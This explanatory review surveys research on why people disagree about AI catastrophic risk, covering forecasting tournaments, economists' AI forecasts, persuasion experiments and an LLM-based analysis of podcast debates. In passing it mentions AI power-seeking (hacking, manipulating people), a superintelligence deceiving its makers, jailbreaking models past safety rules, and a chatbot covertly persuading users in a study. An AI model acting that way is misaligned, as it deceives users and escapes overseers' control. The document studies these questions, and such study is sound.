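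People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. A participant who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a model that resists governments' attempts to shut it down, while a skeptic may picture one that barely meets the definition. James, a skeptic, said that evaluators might find the three dangerous abilities only in a very weak form, and that this would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. If the abilities appeared, James and Yael would see the same evidence and might react more similarly than their forecasts suggest.

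### Why a low estimate can only move a little

The median skeptic, whose estimate is 0.1%, can't consistently expect to change their mind by much. If an event would raise their estimate to 1%, they can't give it more than a 10% chance, because 10% × 1% accounts for all of the 0.1%. They can't give more than a 0.5% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 20%, the concerned group's final median. The researchers dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, for breaking rules of this kind.

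This limit applies to how much skeptics expect to change their views, and they could change them more. The median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to about 1%, if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags, and the concerned group thought some of them were much more likely. When the researchers recalculated the skeptics' VOI for the question about dangerous abilities, using the concerned group's probability that evaluators would find them, it was about 120 times as high. In effect, the concerned group was predicting that the skeptics would be surprised, and by the end of 2030 both groups would know whether this had happened.

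The researchers didn't ask what participants would think if several cruxes happened together. Three events would each raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1% or a little more: evaluators finding dangerous abilities, AI influencing an election on its own initiative, and AI causing two disasters of increasing size. If two of them happened and counted as independent evidence, the estimate would rise to about 9%. They probably wouldn't be independent, since a world with one of these events is more likely to have the others, so the second would add less evidence than the first. The finding that the best crux closes about 5% of the gap applies to one answer at a time. Nobody knows how much all the answers together would close, and adding up the separate scores wouldn't show it.

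### Is the dispute about AI's progress or its effects?

Near-term events would be most likely to settle the disagreement if it were mainly about how fast AI will improve, because everyone can watch that happen. Economists have had a similar argument about AI and growth, and Cunningham wrote in 2025 that they disagreed mainly about the AI, not the economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) by surveying economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

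Each person forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, then forecast it again under each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid), and gave a probability for each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. For the main outcomes, the researchers asked for a low, a middle and a high forecast (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), both overall and for the rapid scenario, and fitted probability curves to the answers. Each person's overall forecast has to be a blend of their forecasts for the scenarios, so the researchers could also work out a curve for slow and moderate progress combined.

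They then divided up the variance, a standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Imagine choosing an economist at random, then choosing a scenario using that economist's probabilities, then choosing a growth rate from that economist's curve. The result can vary because economists differ, because the scenarios differ, and because each economist is unsure. If *Y* is the growth rate, *R* is whether progress is rapid, and *I* is the economist chosen, the total variance splits into four parts:

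Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

*E* stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The table lists the parts in the same order, with each part's share of the variance in economists' forecasts.

| Part of the variance | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 | Share of adults in the labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
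| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from individual uncertainty, not disagreement. At least 98% of the variance that does come from disagreement, in each column, is about how a given level of AI progress would affect the economy. Economists also disagreed about AI progress itself. A quarter gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But this made little difference to their growth forecasts, because they didn't think rapid progress would change growth much. Their median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, a ten-point difference in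 its probability changes the growth forecast by only a tenth of a point.

Karger and colleagues found further support for this when they compared their respondents with the LEAP panel, which answered similar questions in February 2026. LEAP's panelists thought rapid progress was more likely but made much the same economic forecasts.

The method suits catastrophe in one respect, because a forecast of catastrophe also combines forecasts for different scenarios. LEAP's median expert in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If two people accept both figures, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%, their overall forecasts would be 2.8% and 6%, and the second person's odds would be about twice the first's. Even if one were certain of slow progress and the other certain of rapid progress, their odds would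 differ by a factor of only 5.4. In 2022, the odds that the XPT's AI experts gave to an AI catastrophe were 6.3 times the superforecasters', and neither group was certain about the pace of progress. Most of that gap must therefore come from disagreement about what advanced AI would do. The XPT's follow-up survey and the skeptics' 90% forecast for powerful AI by 2100 also support this conclusion.

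The percentages don't carry over, because variance depends on differences in percentage points. It would barely reflect a dispute between someone at 0.01% and someone at 1%, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. For an event that either happens or doesn't, most of the variance will also come from uncertainty about the outcome, however much people disagree.

A more serious problem, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two economists who both accept the rapid scenario may picture different AI systems. Some of the disagreement attributed to economic effects would then really be about AI's abilities. They think this had little effect on their results, because most economists who departed from the scenario's description did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. It could matter more for disagreement about catastrophe,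 because the people most worried about extinction are thinking of AI far beyond the threshold for rapid progress, and of what it might become long after 2030.

### What has happened since 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. The superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general.

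One example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the XPT's superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal there in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

One of the collaboration's cruxes also concerned progress in mathematics. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem.

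By the participants' own forecasts, even a success on that scale should hardly change their views of the risk. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's estimate was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, so they thought a success would be slightly reassuring. The skeptics, though less worried about AI, thought a success was more likely, at 20% compared with the concerned group's 10%.

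The exact criteria matter for another crux, whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behavior. The researchers' list of such behavior includes hacking and manipulating people on its own initiative. Such behavior alone isn't enough for a yes, though someone who reads the question loosely might think it is.

Several of the most informative questions can't be answered yet. The skeptics' top question, for instance, depends on asking the XPT's superforecasters for their estimates again in 2030.

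### Should a good short-range record earn trust about 2100?

If AI experts turn out to be less wrong about AI than superforecasters, as they were on the olympiad question, that seems to be a reason to trust them more about catastrophe. But the effect on an overall estimate can be modest. Suppose someone trusted the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters equally in 2022 and averaged their estimates of extinction from AI, 3% and 0.38%, to get 1.7%. Suppose also that the record since then is three times as probable if the experts are the more reliable group as it would be if the superforecasters were. The experts' estimate should then get three quarters of the weight, which raises the average to 2.3%.

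Even a likelihood ratio of 3 may be too high. AI has progressed quickly on many fronts at once, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have done well on most questions about it, whether or not they had good judgment. A run of correct forecasts is therefore closer to one success than to many. If progress had stalled, the same habit would have produced poor forecasts. The XPT's 38 questions covered more subjects than AI, and the two groups did about equally well on them.

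There is also little evidence that accuracy over a few years carries over to many decades. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on skilled forecasting covers periods of up to two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. A study led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts could beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of questions, but were much less accurate than over two years. The collaboration's conditional forecasts are even harder to judge, because nobody knows how good people are at predicting their own changes of mind. Concerned participants generally said that new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, yet a few lowered theirs substantially during the study because politicians had begun to pay attention.

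Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress have reason to raise their risk estimates based on their own earlier answers, even if they trust the experts no more than before. In the XPT's follow-up, superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%, or 1% if human-level AI arrived by 2070. Someone who now thinks that such AI will probably arrive by then should move most of the way from the first figure to the second. That would still be far below the AI experts' estimate of 6% on the same assumption, so correcting a mistake about timing would close only part of the gap.

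The disagreement about what advanced AI would do is harder to test by 2030, because the groups often make similar near-term forecasts, and the results can't show which group is right when their forecasts are similar. Even if no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that would favor the XPT's superforecasters over its AI experts by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.003, given their forecasts for that date.

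Asking the collaboration's 22 participants for new estimates could provide a better test once most of their 37 questions have answers, which should happen by the end of 2030. Each participant has already said how those answers would change their estimate, so the researchers could check whether the estimates changed as much as predicted, and whether the skeptics who saw a red flag raised theirs tenfold.

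## Does new information change people's estimates of the risk?

Researchers can test what changes people's estimates without waiting for events, by giving people information now and seeing how they respond. If a gap between two groups exists because one knows something the other doesn't, sharing that information should move the less informed group most and bring the two closer together. In the earlier example, if Omar's 20% rested on evidence Ruth hadn't seen, showing it to her should raise her 1% and leave his estimate unchanged.

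Participants in the XPT and the adversarial collaboration argued for months, but their estimates converged little. They already knew more about the subject than most people do, so new information should affect the public's estimates more. Several researchers have tested this by showing people talks, headlines, articles and forecasts about AI.

### How an information experiment works

In a randomized information experiment, researchers usually ask everyone for an estimate, give the information to a randomly chosen group, and then ask everyone again. The control group sees nothing or something irrelevant. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial of this kind in June 2026, with a planned sample of 1,500. Some participants watch a video on how technology can replace workers or one on how it can help them, while the control group watches one on the Coase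 theorem, an economic idea unrelated to AI.

People often change their answer when asked the same question twice, and the control group shows how much of the change comes from being asked again. A good experiment also includes a follow-up survey weeks or months later, because a change measured minutes after people read new information may not last.

Bottan and Preuss measure beliefs about the economy and support for policies separately, and this separation matters just as much in studies of catastrophic risk. Suppose a catastrophe would be 50 times as costly as a law that removes a quarter of the risk. The law is worth having if the risk is above 8%, so someone who puts it at 5% should oppose it. If new evidence raises this person's estimate to 7%, they should still oppose the law. But if they learn instead that the law would remove half of the risk, the threshold falls to 4%, and they should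 support the law even though they still put the risk at 5%. An experiment that measures only policy support would miss the higher estimate in the first case and might mistake the new support in the second for greater fear of AI.

### The Harvard talk

The most striking shift in opinion comes from a study without a control group. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

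*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. For the main question, attendees chose one of seven bands, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys.

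The attendees' median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each band, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same band. After the event, attendees also rated how much they had already known about the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change, in points |
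|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject.)

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as the missing-information explanation predicts. But the talk created a gap between the groups instead of closing one. Familiarity had no significant link to people's estimates before the event, but there was one afterwards, when the people who had known least gave the highest estimates.

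The newcomers also moved away from expert opinion. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, without the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, the median answer was 5%. If information brought laypeople into line with researchers, estimates around 50% should have fallen. The ten self-described experts did lower theirs on average, but only because two of them moved down by about 20 points each.

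The audience was not typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares was the only advocate on stage and is one of the study's two authors. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the reported average rise is too large.

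Without a control group, nobody can tell how much the answers would have changed anyway. Kestin and Soares calculate that their results are 3,734 times as probable if attendees' answers tended to move up than if each change was equally likely to go up or down, so chance is a poor explanation. But an audience that wanted to agree with the speaker would have produced the same result, and anonymous polling reduces that pressure without removing it.

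The measurements were coarse too. A change from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point shift, while a change from 41% to 59% counts as no shift. The timing of the familiarity question is a subtler problem, because people who have just heard a powerful new argument may decide that they hadn't known much before. That would link low familiarity to large shifts even if prior knowledge made no difference.

Even taken at face value, the effect is modest compared with the gaps it might explain. A rise of 12 points from 50% multiplies the odds by about 1.6, whereas the odds of extinction from AI given by the XPT's AI experts were eight times those given by its superforecasters.

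### What randomized experiments find

The largest randomized test of AI-risk messages is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation.

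In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Participants gave their ratings immediately after reading the headlines, and Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up. The ratings also don't measure how much anyone's probability estimate changed, especially as the capability question combined two different things by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem.

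In a smaller experiment, changes in people's beliefs about AI risk did not match changes in their policy preferences. A master's student at Oxford ran the experiment and posted the results on a forum as Johanna. The 1,200 American participants each read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceptions of the risk most. Of its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

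All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. These readers had come to think that regulation would work, which lowers the threshold for supporting it. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Johanna urges caution because this was a first study that tested many things at once, and it used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of an article could explain its effect.

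Telling people that experts expect AI to arrive soon had less effect. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and a control group saw no date. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that the three forecasts taken together increased concern about unemployment but didn't increase support for job retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

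Earlier dates didn't worry people more than later ones. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry by itself, and suggests that people may have found it more believable. Participants may not have trusted the information they were given. The experiment also concerned jobs rather than catastrophic risk, and a single survey can't show whether the extra worry lasted.

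AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll that gave people experts' odds of extinction. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of 11 short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. For someone who started at the sample's average of 24%, a rise of that size multiplies the odds by only about 1.07.

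The argument from expert opinion, which said that experts give extinction a substantial probability, for example 5%, was the worst at raising estimates. A commenter suggested that the experts' figure reassured most participants, because their median estimate before reading anything was 11%. If so, the information failed as a warning but may have worked as it should, by bringing laypeople's estimates closer to those of experts.

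The poll also shows how easily the choice of information can change the result. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The pollsters also included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but presented it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", but people's own reports of being convinced could also be unreliable in larger studies.

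Messages can also motivate people to act without changing their estimate of catastrophe. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, tested messages on 1,063 people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They argue that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They add that AI safety advocates are unusual in being able to respond to such warnings. If that is right, advocates' own reactions are a poor guide to how others will react, because advocates got involved after the argument persuaded them.

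### Do people who know more worry more?

Surveys can compare people who already know different amounts. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things. Experts who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Similarly, 41% of those with little knowledge of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject.

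Field infers that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Safety researchers, who were 9% of the sample, could produce much of this correlation alone. They disagreed far more strongly than academics or industry engineers that the risks are overstated. They probably chose their work because they were already worried, and they know the terms because of that work.

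Field's survey also included an experiment, which helps separate the effect of information from self-selection. Participants read one of four texts chosen at random: a summary of the main worries by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, or an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read.

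The most concerned experts, however, knew slightly less about machine learning methods. A skeptic who attributed their worry to not understanding how AI systems work would therefore have about as much justification as a worried researcher who attributed calm to not understanding safety arguments.

Some respondents doubted the danger but still favored precaution. While 43% thought people overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views.

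According to the "knowledge deficit" model, the public disagrees with experts because it knows too little. The classic evidence against this model comes from climate change. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan et al., 2012) surveyed about 1,500 American adults and found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers worried slightly less on average, whereas the model predicts they would worry more. Greater knowledge went with more concern among people with egalitarian and communal values but with less concern among people with hierarchical and individualist values, so the two groups differed most among their best informed members.

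Kahan and colleagues attributed their finding to people using their knowledge to defend their group's position. A person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, so defending the group's position is reasonable for an individual. If AI risk becomes a matter of group identity, better public understanding could widen the disagreement. Field notes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", but didn't ask survey participants about their political or cultural values. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites research suggesting that negative views of AI may come from a critical mindset rather than a lack of knowledge.

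### Why a change of mind doesn't prove a factual gap

A randomized experiment can show that a message changed people's beliefs, but not that it made them more accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and skilled human persuaders tried to change people's minds about British policy issues in text conversations. AI was more persuasive, apparently because it could fit more factual claims into each conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion. People could barely tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

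Attendees at the Harvard event also rated their confidence in their own estimates. Confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among those who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising confidence and changing estimates as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But people also feel better informed after being given false claims, so greater confidence doesn't show that attendees learned anything true.

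Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted people again five to ten months later. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the Harvard newcomers' 12-point shift faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, less than two points would remain by the following winter. An effect that disappears within a year can't close a lasting gap between groups, though its fading doesn't prove that the original message was false, since people forget true things as well.

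Experiments also guarantee that people receive the message, which ordinary life doesn't. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Basic income never came up for 40% of users in the covert group, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it.

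A briefing on AI risk might therefore persuade the people who sit through it without changing public opinion. That may help explain why the LEAP public's view of AI's importance hardly changed despite nine months of news.

When participants don't change their views, the result is just as hard to interpret. They may disagree because of their values, but they may also distrust the source, have heard the argument before, or need much more than a headline to understand it. Menon and Zhang's respondents could have kept their policy views for any of these reasons.

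Researchers could learn more by testing accuracy as well as worry. Skeptics and concerned experts could each write half of a briefing, which researchers would give to a random half of a large public sample. Everyone in the sample would then make short-range forecasts about AI and estimate the chance of catastrophe. If the briefing improved the short-range forecasts and brought the public's estimates of catastrophe closer to those of people who already knew the material, missing information would be a good explanation for part of the gap. If it changed the estimates of catastrophe without improving the forecasts, persuasion would be the more likely explanation.

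## Do arguments about AI risk divide over facts, causes or values?

Experiments with messages rarely show which part of an argument people accepted or rejected. One person may dismiss a warning because they doubt that powerful AI is coming soon, while another expects it soon but trusts people to control it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong broke recorded arguments into parts to find where they diverge. Their paper, *Why They Disagree*, first appeared in December 2025 and was substantially revised in September 2026. It uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often talk for two or three hours and include prominent AI developers and critics.

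### Five kinds of premise

A premise is a statement that someone relies on to reach a conclusion. The researchers sort premises into five types. The examples in the table come from Yann LeCun and from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent AI.

| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Something is or was the case | People can trick today's AI systems into ignoring their safety rules |
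| Forecast | Something will happen | Human-level AI will arrive gradually |
| Cause | One thing leads to another or prevents it | The more capable an AI system is, the more harm it can do |
| Definition | What a term covers | "Existential risk" means the destruction of humanity |
| Evaluation | Something is good or bad | The destruction of humanity would be bad |

Disputes about current facts, forecasts and causes are all factual in the broad sense, because they concern how the world is, will be or works. Disputes about evaluations concern values. Disputes about definitions fall in between, because people who disagree about what counts as a catastrophe can be disagreeing about what matters.

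Some claims are hard to assign to a single type. In the 2025 version, Yampolskiy's claim that current work on AI safety is inadequate counts as a current fact, although "inadequate" is partly a judgment about how much safety is enough.

### From an interview to a root conflict

Language models do nearly all the reading. At most stages, two models work separately, and a third compares their answers and settles the differences. In the 2025 version, the first two were DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the third was GPT-4.1. The models first summarize what each guest said about AI, then break the summary into conclusions, the premises behind each conclusion, and the links between premises. A link can mean that one premise implies another, that several premises support a point together, or that the speaker is judging an outcome to be good or bad.

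People rarely state every premise, so the models add the ones an argument needs to be complete and mark them as unstated. If a guest says that people should stop building AI because it could kill everyone, the missing premise is that killing everyone would be bad. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments. They found no invented content and had no reservations about 196 of them.

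Next, the models sorted the conclusions by topic and labeled each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about AI. For extinction, they compared 9,182 pairs, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion, and found a genuine disagreement in about 7,500. In the other pairs, the two guests were talking about different things or their views were compatible.

For each disagreeing pair, the models list every point where the premises conflict, an average of 2.6 per pair, and mark which conflicts follow from others. Suppose one guest wants to pause AI development and another doesn't, because the first expects AI to become dangerous suddenly and the second expects years of warning. Their conflict over the pause follows from their conflict over the warning, so only the one over the warning is a *root*. A pair can have more than one root. If it has one causal root and one forecast root, each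 type counts for half of the pair.

The human reviewers checked how well the models had reconstructed the arguments. For the later steps, the main evidence of reliability is agreement between the models. In the extinction debate, both working models found the same conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they gave it the same type 85% of the time. The type assigned to any single conflict is therefore uncertain, and agreement can't reveal mistakes that all the models make.

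### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun finds it implausible that a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence will wipe out humanity. He argues that AI will improve gradually, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that people can design AI systems to behave as intended. He expects safety to improve along with capability, as it did with jet engines over decades of small improvements. Yampolskiy concludes that catastrophe is likely, because no test can rule out that a superintelligent system is deceiving its makers, and a single failure could be irreversible.

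Neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy wants humanity to die out. The models include that value as an unstated premise in Yampolskiy's argument. LeCun's argument doesn't need it, because he argues that the disaster won't happen. In the revised analysis, they disagree about how gradually capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Engineers made jet engines safe by studying what went wrong and trying again. If AI improves in small steps, its early failures should be small enough to learn from in the same way, but nobody could learn from a failure that kills everyone. By the table's definitions, these are disagreements about a forecast and a cause.

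The 2025 version instead traced the same disagreement to whether people can control advanced AI at all. It classified this as a dispute about current fact, although the AI in question doesn't exist yet. Neither version found a conflict of values, but the exact point where two arguments split evidently depends on how the analysis is done.

The method also can't show whether the two would agree about acceptable risk, because their factual dispute is enough to explain their opposite conclusions.

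### Where arguments about extinction split

The researchers needed a baseline to judge whether a type of root is common or rare. If most premises are about current facts, most conflicts would be too, even if people disagreed at random. So for each pair of guests, they pooled both guests' premises and calculated each type's share, then averaged the shares over all pairs.

In the 2025 version, LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments have 43 premises in total: 20 current facts, eight causes, six forecasts, five evaluations and four definitions. A premise picked at random would be a current fact about 47% of the time and an evaluation about 12% of the time. The table compares the average of such shares with the roots that the models found.

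| Type | Share of roots | Expected share | Share of roots in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% | 28.7% | 36.9% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 26.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | 18.8% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% | 1.2% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% | 17.3% |

(The 2025 figures add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Disagreements stem from forecasts 2.4 times as often as the baseline predicts, and from current facts half as often as it predicts. The guests seem to agree on much of what today's AI is like but disagree about what will follow from it. The skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also disagreed mainly about what would happen.

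The 7,500 pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions in different combinations, so they contain much less information than 7,500 separate arguments would. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of conclusions instead of pairs. The differences between the first two columns held up for every type except definitions. For evaluations, the 5.4-point shortfall has a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 7.9 points.

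The combined share of causes, forecasts and current facts is a solid result, at about 82% of the roots in the 2025 version of the paper and 85% in the 2026 version. The makeup of the remaining roots is less solid. It shifted from definitions to evaluations, whose share rose ninefold. The revised version covers many more pairs and allows several roots per pair, and either change may have contributed to the shift. According to the first version's abstract, the disputes over extinction and over jobs involved no "significant disagreements on moral values". The revised abstract claims only that these disputes arise "primarily" from causes and forecasts, which the new figures support.

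Not every evaluation is moral. The models labeled one conflict between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "epistemological" because it concerned whether anyone can validly assign probabilities to AI doom, and the researchers reclassified it as an evaluation. They made few such changes, so the effect on the totals is small, but the 11.1% classed as evaluations includes disputes over standards of evidence.

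### AI companions and human relationships

The same method gave a different result for the debate over AI's effect on human relationships, including whether AI companions relieve loneliness or replace other people. Evaluations made up 29.6% of the roots in that debate and definitions 10.4%, for a total of 40%, compared with 15% in the debate over extinction.

Some of the guests' disagreement was about what counts as a real relationship. Some thought a warm, expressive robot could form a genuine bond with a person. Others thought a deep relationship requires consciousness or shared mortality, so AI can only imitate one. Two people could agree about how a lonely person feels after a year with an AI companion and still disagree about whether the AI is that person's friend.

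However, guests also talk about values more often on this subject, so evaluations would be expected to make up a larger share of the roots. Evaluations exceeded their expected share by only 4.0 percentage points and definitions by 6.4, and neither difference is statistically significant. The sample had just 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, and the confidence interval for evaluations runs from 8.8 points below the expected share to 17.2 points above it. The evidence that values matter unusually much in this debate is therefore weak. Causes were still the largest group of roots, at 42.3%.

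Even so, the models classified nearly a third of the roots in this debate as evaluations, so a general inability to recognize value conflicts doesn't explain the findings on extinction.

### Is the dispute really not about values?

Guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated. In the 2025 version, the researchers suggest that speakers omit values they consider obvious or widely shared. That is a good explanation for omitting "human extinction would be bad". But the models add only the unstated premises an argument needs to be complete. An argument that AI is dangerous can be complete without saying how much risk the speaker would accept in return for, say, faster medical progress, so the models won't add that, and a disagreement over the trade-off would go unrecorded.

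The unstated values also affect the baseline. If the models add "human extinction is bad" to many arguments, the expected share of evaluations rises because of a premise that hardly anyone disputes. If 42.5% of the evaluations in the extinction debate were unstated, removing only those from the baseline would lower the expected share from 16.6% to about 10%, slightly below the actual 11.1%. This test is lopsided because it keeps unstated premises of other types, but it shows that whether values cause fewer disputes than expected depends on which premises the baseline includes.

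The researchers also compared the roots with all the conflicts the models had found. By that measure, forecasts are no more common among the roots than expected. Evaluations make up 16.1% of all conflicts, about the same as their share of premises, but only 11.1% of the roots. So the guests clashed over values about as often as chance would predict, but the models tended to trace these clashes to other disagreements. Part of the reason may be that a speaker has to describe an outcome before judging it. The finding that about 85% of the roots concern facts, forecasts or causes doesn't depend on any baseline.

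Another difficulty is that speakers can present a value conflict as a causal claim. Four guests argued that fear of AI doom distracts people from more concrete harms and leads to harmful regulation, which holds back the growth of knowledge. Someone could accept all of this and still favor regulation because they care more about preventing extinction than about faster progress.

Observers may also see causal disagreement where the disagreement is moral. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, had 95 Americans read a short conversation between two managers who disagree about opening a daycare center at work. The managers argue about consequences, such as absenteeism and legal liability, in one version and about what is right and fair in the other. Readers of the consequences version rated the causal disagreement at 4.08 out of 5 and the moral disagreement at 2.15.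 Readers of the moral version rated the moral disagreement at 3.54 but the causal disagreement almost as high, at 3.26.

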